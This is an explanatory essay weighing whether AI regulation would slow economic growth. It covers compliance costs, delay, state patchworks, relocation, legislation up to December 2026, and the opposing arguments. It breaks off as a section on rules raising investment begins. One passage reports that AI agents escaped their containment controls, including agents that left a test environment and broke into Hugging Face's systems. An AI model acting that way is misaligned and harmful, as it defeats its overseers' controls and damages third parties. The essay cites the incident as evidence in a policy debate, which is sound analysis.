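# Would AI regulation slow economic growth? The arguments, and the evidence from other regulated technologies

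## What is claimed, and how a rule can affect growth

AI regulation means laws and other binding requirements on building, selling or using artificial intelligence systems. Examples include a law that requires companies to report accidents involving their AI and a ban on selling a system until a regulator has cleared it. Opponents argue that such rules reduce output, jobs and investment, or push them to other states and countries. Supporters answer that well-made rules cost little, make customers more willing to buy, and prevent losses that would hurt the economy.

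The opponents' argument already shapes policy in the United States. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump set out to curb state AI laws that "threaten to stymie innovation" (Federal Register, 2025). David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote in 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" (NDTV, *Trump signs order giving government access to AI models before release*).

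The claim that AI regulation slows growth can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The broadest claim is that AI rules slow the whole economy. A narrower one is that they slow one sector, either the firms that build AI (developers) or the firms that use it in their own business (deployers). The third is that they move activity elsewhere. If a rule sends a data centre from Virginia to Ohio, Virginia loses jobs and tax revenue, but national output stays about the same. This is relocation, whereas a net loss occurs when a rule stops the data centre from being built anywhere.

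A sector can also shrink without shrinking the whole economy, because its engineers and capital move to other uses, though usually somewhat less productive ones. But a sharp fall in AI-related investment would probably show up in national GDP figures. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by the White House's economic advisers, puts that investment's contribution to GDP at an annualised 1.3% in the first half of 2025, before any gain in productivity.

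### Level effects and growth-rate effects

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year. It can rise because people work more, because firms install more equipment, or because the same labour and equipment yield more. Economists measure the last of these as total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In rich countries, which already have a great deal of capital, productivity is the main source of long-run growth. It also responds late to new technology. The White House economists point out that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. So two or three years of normal GDP figures after an AI rule was adopted would not show that the rule had left productivity unharmed.

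A rule can lower output in two ways. A level effect permanently lowers output by a fixed share, while a growth-rate effect makes output fall further each year below what it would have been. For example, an economy that produces 100 today and grows 2% a year would produce about 181 in thirty years. A rule that permanently lowered output by 1% would reduce that to about 179, and a rule that took 0.1 percentage points off growth each year would reduce it to about 176.

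| Year | No rule | Output 1% lower, once | Growth 0.1 points lower every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 101.0 | 101.9 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 120.7 | 120.7 |
| 20 | 148.6 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| 30 | 181.1 | 179.3 | 175.9 |

The one-off loss is larger for the first ten years. By year thirty, slower growth reduces that year's output by 2.9%, almost three times as much as the one-off loss. When the losses are added up as shares of each year's output, the total from slower growth overtakes the total from the one-off loss in the twentieth year. A level effect still matters, since US GDP is roughly $30 trillion and 1% of that is $300 billion a year.

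Confusing the growth rate of GDP with its level makes numbers in this debate look further apart than they are. The White House economists estimate that the Trump administration's deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, which compounds to an economy 6 to 17% larger by 2045. The 0.8 and the 17 therefore come from the same forecast. That forecast covers deregulation across the whole economy, so it does not measure what AI rules would cost. Most published forecasts of AI's own effect on GDP estimate the level instead.

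A rule has a growth-rate effect only if it keeps slowing the arrival of new ideas year after year, which an annual audit bill does not do by itself. In *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026) attribute economists' disagreement over AI and growth largely to differing assumptions about whether AI mainly automates existing tasks or also speeds up research. If it speeds up research, a rule that holds AI back could lower the growth rate itself. If it mostly automates tasks, the loss is more likely to be a level effect, and possibly a temporary one.

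### The channels

Compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a rule, including staff time, audits and legal advice. On its own, it is rarely large relative to a country's economy. If, to use invented figures, AI activity makes up 3% of GDP and rules raise its costs by 2%, the direct loss is 0.06% of GDP. Anyone who forecasts a loss of several per cent is relying on some other effect of the rules.

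A rule is more likely to slow growth by causing delay. If AI would add 0.5% to output each year for ten years and a rule holds everything back by one year, output runs about 0.5% below its potential path for ten years and catches up in the eleventh. The total loss is substantial, about 5% of one year's output. The proportional loss can be larger for an individual product. A six-month review takes up half the selling life of a model that its successor will overtake in a year, but only a twentieth of the remaining patent life of a medicine with ten years left.

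Some compliance costs are the same for every firm. A $500,000 audit takes 10% of the revenue of a company with sales of $5 million and 0.001% of the revenue of one with sales of $50 billion. Such fixed costs can keep small firms out and so protect large ones. This concern applies more to deployers and small developers than to the makers of the largest models, whose fixed costs are very large even without regulation. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train, according to an estimate that the White House economists cite. A $5 million compliance programme would add about 1% to that.

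Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what a rule will require or whether it will last. A firm considering an investment it cannot resell has reason to wait until the rule is settled, even if the rule turns out to be mild. US rules can change sharply between presidents. The Biden administration set a fuel-economy standard of 50.4 miles per gallon for cars of model year 2031, and in 2025 the Trump administration proposed lowering it to 34.5, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). AI policy has also been reversed. In 2023 Biden ordered developers to hand over the results of their safety tests, and Trump revoked that order on the first day of his new term, NDTV reports. Uncertainty is not clearly an argument for having no rules, because deregulating by executive order, which the next president can undo, also creates uncertainty, while a stable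 statute can reduce it.

Whether a firm can avoid a rule by relocating depends on what triggers the rule. A site-based rule, such as a permit requirement for a data centre, applies only to what a firm builds or operates in a place, so the firm can avoid it by building elsewhere. A sales-based rule applies to anyone who sells into a place, wherever the firm is. A Californian developer that moved to Texas would still be subject to European sales rules unless it stopped selling in Europe, and then European customers would bear much of the loss.

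Rules can also help growth in three ways. They can build trust. Buyers who cannot judge a product's quality hold back from good products as well as bad ones, and an audit or a reporting duty can bring them in. Common standards save money for firms that sell across the US and would otherwise have to meet a patchwork of differing state laws. Rules can also prevent losses. Le Quesne and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which firms adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of any harm they cause. The best policy in that model is gradual adoption, with a tax on AI use that falls as the risks become clearer. This result is theoretical and depends on the harm being hard to reverse.

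Prevented losses are also hard to see in GDP, because nobody records accidents that did not happen, and the money a hospital spends recovering from a cyberattack counts as output. Le Quesne and colleagues report Acemoglu's related point that profitable but harmful uses of AI can raise measured productivity while leaving people worse off. A rule against such uses might lower GDP and still be worth having.

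### Kinds of rule

"Regulation" covers instruments that have little in common economically.

| Kind of rule | What a firm has to do | Channels it mainly engages |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans, report incidents, admit auditors | Compliance cost, trust, common standards |
| Liability | Pay for harm after it happens | Prevented losses; uncertainty until courts settle who pays |
| Approval before sale | Wait until a regulator clears the product | Delay, fixed costs, trust, prevented losses |
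| Data rules | Limit what data it collects, shares and reuses | Compliance cost, fixed costs, trust |
| Siting and permit rules | Obtain permission to build | Delay, relocation, prevented local harm |

Approval before sale carries the most risk for growth because it keeps a product off the market while the regulator decides. Economists have proposed softer versions. Le Quesne and colleagues summarise one by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in which a regulator lets most AI systems go on sale immediately, sends only the risky ones into a restricted trial, and then decides based on the results.

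Liability causes no delay, and it copes better with harms that nobody foresaw. In the same review, Kretschmer and colleagues argue for placing liability mainly on the firms that adapt and deploy AI, because fixed lists of risky uses go out of date. The drawback is that a firm may not learn its obligations until a court rules.

Data rules can weaken or strengthen competition. The best-known example is the GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Small firms may find such a law harder to comply with than large firms do. But Vipra and Korinek argue that limits on hoarding and reusing data can make it easier for new firms to enter a market.

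US policy on siting has recently moved towards less regulation. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of projects they approve. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that in 2025 the White House council that oversees these reviews withdrew its longstanding rules and agencies followed with their own. That July, Trump also signed an order to speed up permits for data centres. A state could therefore have strict disclosure rules for AI models but easy permits for the data centres that run them, so calling it simply "regulated" would be misleading.

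### How economists isolate the effect of a rule

Comparing a sector before and after a rule is a misleading way to measure the rule's effect, because other things change at the same time. For example, interest rates may rise, a new technology may arrive or a pandemic may end. Governments also tend to regulate industries that are booming or in trouble, and both booms and crises usually fade with or without a law.

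To separate a rule's effect from other changes, difference-in-differences compares the change in a regulated group with the change in a similar unregulated group over the same period. Suppose investment in regulated firms falls from 100 to 90 after a rule, while investment in similar unregulated firms falls from 100 to 94. A before-and-after comparison would put the rule's effect at a loss of 10. Difference-in-differences puts it at 4, because investment in the unregulated firms also fell by 6. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers can check whether they did before the rule, but not whether they would have continued to.

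Comparing a regulated group with an unregulated one can give a misleading result when investment moves between them. If both start at 100 units and a rule shifts 3 units from the regulated group to the unregulated one, the groups end at 97 and 103. The estimated loss is 6, even though total investment hasn't changed. A large drop in the regulated place therefore can't be treated as a net loss until researchers show where the activity went.

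When a single country or state adopts a rule, there may be no similar place to compare it with. Researchers can use a method called synthetic control to construct a comparison from a weighted average of unregulated places that together tracked the regulated one before the rule. For example, a mix of 50% of one state, 30% of another and 20% of a third might match ten years of employment in a state before it passed a law. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect of the law. Repeating the procedure on places that passed no law shows how often a gap of that size appears by chance.

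Both methods are hard to apply to AI. The laws are recent, few places have passed them, and the AI boom has affected states very unevenly, so a mix of states that tracked California in 2018 may not resemble it now. Sales-based rules also change the behaviour of firms everywhere, which leaves few unaffected firms for comparison.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, though Congress has tried repeatedly during 2026 to pass one. In early June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted, or overridden, state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that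 it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it was mainly a disclosure bill, with audit and incident-reporting requirements that varied with the developer's size, and its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Trahan has since revised the bill.

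Two stronger proposals have followed it. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, set civil penalties and create emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). On 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

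Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again.

The White House relies on voluntary agreements. An order of June 2026 set up voluntary government access to AI models before release. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). A White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's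 current approach. If that is right, the cost of a federal licensing law is the cost of what it requires beyond what companies already do under the accord, which is smaller than its cost compared with no oversight.

State laws apply in the meantime. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York passed a frontier law, the RAISE Act, the same year. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, shortly before the Great American AI Act appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trump's order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, so developers must comply with laws that courts may strike down.

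The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is applying its binding requirements in stages. The Act applies largely based on where AI is sold, so American developers with European customers have to comply whatever Congress decides.

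## The case that AI regulation would slow growth

Few of the people who make this case object to every rule. Joshua Levine grants in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that not all regulation halts innovation. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues in *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization* (2025), testimony to a congressional committee, that consumer-protection law, liability law, product recalls and insurance already discipline companies that build or use AI. Both oppose new law aimed at AI itself, particularly rules that make a firm show that a system is safe before anyone may use it. The White House and several economists share the wider case, which consists of six arguments that a reader can accept or reject separately.

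### Delay would cost output in every industry

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that, like electricity, it can raise output in almost every industry.
2. AI rules slow its development or its spread.
3. Therefore AI rules cost output across the whole economy, and not only in AI firms.

The size of the loss depends on how much AI will add to GDP. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists forecasts of a GDP increase ranging from about 1% to more than 45%. If the gain arrives evenly over ten years, a one-year delay reduces GDP in each of those years by a tenth of the total gain. The dollar figures below assume a US GDP of $30 trillion.

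| Forecast | Rise in GDP after ten years | Annual loss from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist | 0.9 to 1.6% | $27 to $48 billion |
| Goldman Sachs (a global forecast, applied here to the US) | 7% | $210 billion |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, Bank for International Settlements | 20 to 45% | $600 billion to $1.35 trillion |

So delay would sacrifice little growth if Acemoglu is right and a great deal if Aldasoro and colleagues are. People who expect AI to transform the economy have the most reason to worry about delay, though they usually also have the most reason to worry about the harm such powerful systems could do.

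The loss would grow every year if AI also speeds up research. Rinehart thinks such a speedup is possible but far from certain (*The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, 2026).

Rinehart's own evidence also supports the main objection, that firms adopt new technology slowly even without regulation. American manufacturers began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity overtook steam only around 1920, and the switch wasn't complete until the 1940s. AI has so far had modest effects on whole firms. Danish surveys of 25,000 workers in 2023 and 2024 found that chatbots saved them 2.8% of their time and had no measurable effect on pay or employment. A study of more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the US found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no significant effect in small firms. If firms need years to reorganise around a technology, a six-month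 review of the newest model may do little to slow growth, because customers are still learning to use the previous one. The Danish surveys covered early chatbots, though, and firms may adapt faster to current systems, which can do much more unaided.

Levine answers that rules burden the firms that adopt AI as well as the firms that build it. If a factory needed fresh approval whenever it altered a model or gave it a new task, it would run fewer experiments to learn what AI is good for. Rinehart's historical example doesn't support this argument. Rinehart says factory electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when looser regulation let firms experiment, but the economic historian Paul David, on whom Rinehart relies, attributed the change to a fall in the real price of power from state-regulated utilities. Levine's argument doesn't depend on that example, but it concerns rules on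 the everyday use of AI, so it has much less force against a law that requires a few frontier developers to publish their safety plans.

### The losses would be invisible

1. A rule can prevent products that nobody has yet invented.
2. Voters and officials notice accidents, but they can't notice products that never appear.
3. Therefore governments underrate the cost of rules and adopt too many.

Levine calls this the opportunity cost of regulation. In the short run, it includes the money spent administering a rule and the output firms give up. In the long run, it consists of products that are never made, and Levine does not estimate their value.

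People can see which products regulation has held back only when another place gets them sooner. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter article from Out of Control, cites propranolol, a heart and blood-pressure drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1968, three years after it reached Europe. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, made a similar argument on a Cato Institute podcast in July 2026. In Cochrane's view, Europe's rejection of genetically modified food and the halt to nuclear power each deprived a generation of the benefits.

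The accidents that a rule prevents are also invisible, so invisibility alone is no reason to think that governments tend to over-regulate. The usual reply is that officials face lopsided incentives, because they can expect an inquiry if they approve a dangerous product but no consequences if they block a useful one. This is plausible for an agency that can block products, such as the FDA. It does not apply to a disclosure law, under which no official decides whether a product goes ahead.

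Levine also claims that the EU AI Act is already dissuading leading developers from launching products in Europe. Researchers can check this claim against launch dates, though a late launch is a smaller loss than a product that never exists.

### Fixed costs protect the largest firms

1. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a small firm as for a large one.
2. Large firms can also afford to lobby over what the rule contains.
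3. Therefore rules shield large firms from new competitors, and innovation suffers.

Cochrane argues that some people at AI companies favour regulation because it would protect those companies from competition. A developer may have put $100 billion into models that lose half their value in about six months and have yet to earn a profit. It most fears a newcomer that builds on its ideas cheaply, and a licensing rule would keep newcomers out. Cochrane says bankers have long asked for regulation on public-spirited grounds and ended up with rules that helped banks. Levine expects AI audits and impact assessments to help established firms in the same way, because they suit companies that already have large legal teams.

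Legislators can respond by exempting small firms, as they have for frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to large developers. Rinehart estimated that the RAISE Act would take a company between 1,070 and 2,810 hours of work in the first year, or roughly half to one and a half full-time jobs, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Cochrane predicts that AI will handle compliance, legal work and personnel so cheaply that very small companies can compete with large ones. If that happens, compliance will get cheaper for the firms this argument is meant to defend, which weakens its premise about fixed costs.

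The best reply is that regulation can also cover deployers, the businesses that use AI but may not build it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as the legislature passed it, put duties on firms that use AI for important decisions, such as whom to hire or insure. According to Levine, dozens of small businesses and startups in the state told the governor and legislators that they were worried about the law.

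Supporters of regulation also claim to be protecting small firms from large ones. Fortune (2026) reports that critics of President Trump's attempt to override state AI laws call it a gift to AI giants. Each side could be right about different rules, since heavy audit requirements can protect a large developer from competition by startups, and immunity from liability can protect it from lawsuits by its customers.

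### Fifty states would multiply the cost

1. Each state can regulate AI products sold to its residents.
2. States are passing laws that differ from one another.
3. A firm that sells nationwide has to satisfy all of them.
4. Therefore state laws cost more than a single national law that protected people equally well.

Rinehart calls state laws the biggest risk to AI innovation, and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has campaigned for federal preemption on similar grounds. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares the patchwork of state laws to medieval shipping on the Rhine, where boats had to stop at one tollbooth after another. Some Democrats agree. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's AI law while warning about a patchwork, and later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

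Trump described a different mechanism in 2025, saying that with fifty sets of laws, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules." Levine calls this the Sacramento effect, after California's capital. The two complaints are hard to reconcile. If each state's law acts as a toll, costs rise with every state that legislates. If firms instead build one product that meets the strictest state's standard, they pay once, and the cost depends on how strict that state is and hardly at all on how many others have passed laws.

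People who warn of a patchwork of state AI laws usually count bills. David Sacks, the White House adviser, has cited 1,200 bills and spoken of fifty states going in fifty directions. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, publishes its own tally. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026), written for AEI, also includes a tally. In *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, looked instead at which bills became law and which laws bind AI companies.

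| Who counted | Period | Bills | Laws enacted | Laws that bind AI developers or deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | 2024 | More than 600 | Fewer than 100 | Not counted |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | 2025 | More than 1,000 | About 100, in 38 states | Not counted |
| MultiState.ai, a bill tracker that Hayden cites | 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | 26 |
| Free State Foundation | March 2026 | 726 still pending | Not counted | Not counted |
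| Hayden | 2023 to 2025 | Not counted | 276 | 33, in 12 states |

Hayden's main result is that 12% of state AI laws regulate AI companies. These 33 laws bind developers, deployers or both, so the share aimed at developers may well be smaller. Separately, Hayden also found that 12% of the bills introduced in 2025 became law. Of the laws enacted that year, 19% put duties on private AI companies.

Hayden's count shows that the number of bills is a poor guide to the number of rules. The 276 laws include 43 state budgets and dozens of laws that make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), so a low percentage is unsurprising. But the count doesn't measure what the rules cost, and thirty-three laws in twelve states could still cost a great deal if they conflict.

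The state laws that Hayden describes as a growing consensus share aims but differ in their details, including how they define "high risk" AI. California requires chatbots to remind users at intervals that they are talking to a machine, while Maine forbids chatbots used in trade to mislead customers into thinking they are human. Hayden's count stops in 2025. In the first half of 2026, fourteen more states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Republicans controlled eight of those states and Democrats six, so the number of laws is growing even as the two parties move closer on the issue.

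Neither side has counted how many incompatible duties apply to the same product, which would settle the matter. Even if there were many, the patchwork argument would only support replacing state laws with one federal law, and would give no reason to prefer a weak federal law to a strong one. Hayden accepts the argument for a single federal law, but favours one that leaves states free to add protections for children and consumers.

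### Early rules would miss their target

1. Nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause.
2. Rules based on guesses will miss the real harms and burden useful products.
3. Governments find it hard to repeal a rule once it exists.
4. Therefore they should wait for harms to appear and rely on existing law until then.

This argument became prominent in July 2026, when sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists released the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's statement *We Must Act Now* (2026). They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI. Nearly 2,000 people signed within days, including Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

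Cochrane replied that the signatories had skipped the steps economists should take before proposing a rule, which are to identify a market failure, show that the rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. Instead, he said, they admitted that they did not understand what AI would do and asked to steer it anyway. He expects approval before sale to turn into censorship, because officials who can block a chatbot will start by checking its answers on politically sensitive subjects. The economics writer Noah Smith also held back from signing. His *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* opens with the politician's fallacy, the mistake of reasoning from "we must do something" to "we must do this".

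In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026), Bronwyn Howell of AEI argues that AI leaders should look for solutions within their own companies before they turn to politicians.

Some people outside the free-market camp also worry that AI rules would be badly aimed. Daniel Carpenter (2024), a Harvard scholar of drug regulation, finds that FDA-style approval would fit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simply, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a 2024 report for the European Commission, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi pointed out that some leading models had already exceeded that threshold.

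The main objection is that some harms have already happened. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had escaped the controls meant to contain them. In one case, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is also a textbook market failure of the kind Cochrane asked for, because the developer's experiment harmed a firm that had no part in it. Acemoglu objects more broadly that societies are so complex that disrupting them can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences, so they need to pay attention before the disruption comes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints his objection from an earlier Cochrane essay that disputes it.

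Cochrane answers that people can fix problems as they arise, as they did with aircraft, and that regulators never told Orville Wright how to set the flaps. The disagreement depends on whether society could learn and recover from the first serious AI failure. Society could do so after early plane crashes because each killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to study. The case for waiting to regulate AI is strong only if its worst failures would be similar.

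AI rules have so far been easier to undo than one would expect from this argument. Trump revoked Biden's order on safety testing, and Colorado's legislature postponed its AI law before enforcement began, although it failed to rewrite the law in a special session called for that purpose. Neither measure had been in force long enough for an agency and an industry to depend on it, so these cases don't show that an established AI regulator would be easy to remove.

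### Investment would go elsewhere

1. AI companies and their investors can choose where to operate.
2. They prefer places with fewer rules.
3. Therefore a strict state or country loses investment, and the world is no safer, because the same work continues elsewhere.

In the US, this argument is about China. Trump has said that state laws are too risky in an industry that spends trillions of dollars and is racing China, according to Fortune. Cochrane says the US can slow AI at home but not in China, and cites the Chinese rulers of the 1400s, who destroyed their own ocean-going fleet because they thought it destabilized society. Within the US, the worry is that firms will move to other states. Daniel O'Keefe, who ran Connecticut's economic development department, told legislators considering an AI bill that "most businesses will default to shifting their operations elsewhere."

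In Europe the case rests mainly on the report by Draghi, who counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Of the European startups that reached a $1 billion valuation between 2008 and 2021, nearly 30% moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Levine adds that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology firms are American and three are European, and calls the EU's regulatory approach a key culprit. The Council of Economic Advisers puts private AI investment between 2013 and 2024 at more than $470 billion in the US and roughly $50 billion in the EU.

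The European figures show an investment gap but don't show that regulation caused it. The EU adopted its AI Act only in 2024, so the Act can't explain a gap that built up over the previous decade. The GDPR took effect in 2018, halfway through that decade. Draghi also blamed Europe's fragmented national markets and the shortage of finance available to growing companies. Levine could fairly answer that investors anticipate rules and that Europe's cautious approach to technology is much older than either law. But if that approach is the cause, the effect of any one law is very hard to separate from everything else that distinguishes Europe.

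China is a poor example of a lax competitor. Cochrane himself notes that the Chinese government already censors what AI models say, and since 2023 it has required security reviews of many chatbots before the public can use them. If approval before sale did as much damage as this argument implies, it should be holding back Chinese developers too. But China may offset the burden with public money, since the Council of Economic Advisers estimates its government's AI spending in 2025 at $56 billion. A political test may also be narrower than a safety test and easier to pass.

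O'Keefe's warning holds for rules based on where a company operates, but not for rules based on where it sells. A company's move to another state would also shift economic activity within the country without a net loss. The warning is therefore a reason for Connecticut to be cautious, but it is little evidence about national growth.

### Which premises evidence can test

Several of the premises are predictions about how firms and governments respond to new rules, and we can check them against the record of other regulated technologies.

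| Premise | What one would expect to see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Rules slow the development or spread of a technology | Regulated places adopt it later than similar unregulated places |
| Rules keep products off the market | Fewer or later launches where rules are stricter |
| Fixed costs favour large firms | Fewer new firms, and a larger market share for the biggest, after a rule arrives |
| Differing state laws multiply costs | Firms spend more for each state they add, or stop selling in some states |
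| Governments rarely repeal rules | Rules outlast the evidence that justified them |
| Investment moves to places with fewer rules | Investment falls in the regulated place and rises in its neighbours |

For the case about national growth, the last row matters only if investment also falls in total.

This kind of evidence can't settle other premises. The claim that AI will matter as much as electricity is a forecast, and the forecasts differ by a factor of almost fifty. The history of regulation can't show whether a society could recover from the first serious AI failure, because that depends on the technology. The claim about invisible losses is only partly testable. Comparing countries can reveal products that people could buy in one country but not in another, but not products that rules prevented everywhere.

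## The case that AI regulation need not slow growth

Many supporters of AI rules agree with their opponents that AI could add a great deal to output. *We Must Act Now*, the July 2026 statement that Cochrane attacked, says AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It predicts "major gains in living standards" as well as a risk of large-scale job losses. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

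Some of the signers build or finance AI. SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the investor Vinod Khosla and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, along with nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that the chief economists of both companies also signed. These people are hardly enemies of AI, though Cochrane's suspicion that AI companies want rules to keep newcomers out applies to some of them.

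The statement names no particular rule, and Axios (2026) attributes its broad support to that vagueness. Acemoglu signed because he wants developers to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, a concern more about AI's direction than its speed. Korinek, a University of Virginia economist on leave at Anthropic, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." The signatures are therefore little evidence of what any given law would cost.

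Advocates of AI regulation often conflate four claims: that the rules cost little, that they can raise investment and adoption, that they prevent losses, and that some lost growth is worth accepting. The first three are reasons to doubt that regulation slows growth overall, while the fourth is a reason to regulate even if it does. Someone could consistently think that California's SB 53 costs almost nothing and that a licensing law would be expensive but worth it.

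### Rules on frontier developers cost little

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Few companies meet both tests. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, points out that it harmonises directly with existing rules. A developer that already complies in California should therefore have less to do in New York than the patchwork argument suggests.

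Few official figures exist. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 counts costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, so it tells us little about costs to developers. The most useful estimate for developers is the one cited earlier from Will Rinehart of AEI, an opponent of the RAISE Act, of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $214,000 to $562,000, or roughly 0.1% of the $490 million that Grok 4 cost to train. The estimate is rough, because Rinehart got it by asking leading language models to read the bill before the governor signed it. But the true cost would have to be about nine times the upper figure to reach even 1% of Grok 4's training cost.

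The EU AI Act costs much more for some firms than for others. It covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and separately "high-risk" systems, which firms use for things like hiring or running critical infrastructure. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost for general-purpose models under the European Parliament's demanding draft in its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023). For high-risk systems, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the European Commission's estimate and warns that the true cost could be higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites other estimates, and *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports one by Germany's Federal Statistical Office.

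| Rule | Estimated cost | Who made or reported the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, large frontier developers | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | Rinehart, for AEI |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model | The Future Society |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 6% to 10% added to investment | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs | *Red Teaming AI Policy* |
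| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | About $600,000 to start, then $100,000 a year | German Federal Statistical Office |

The claim is well supported in the first two rows but poorly supported in the last three, where fixed costs could be a heavy burden on small firms.

Even for frontier developers, these figures include compliance spending but not the cost of delay. If a model earns $5 billion over a selling life of one year, holding it back for a month could cost its developer up to about $400 million, more than 700 times Rinehart's upper estimate. This objection applies to rules that require approval before sale, and hardly at all to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 53 is also cheap partly because legislators left out requirements from its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and the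 ability to shut a model down completely.

A rule that costs firms little may also change little. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (New York State Senate, 2025), State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had volunteered to follow the EU's code of practice for AI models, and took this as proof that such rules are workable. But if firms would do the work anyway, the law may add nothing. Bores answers in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that companies have broken voluntary commitments and undercut one another on safety to ship faster. If he is right, a legal minimum costs careful firms almost nothing and stops careless ones from profiting by cutting corners.

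### Rules can raise investment and adoption

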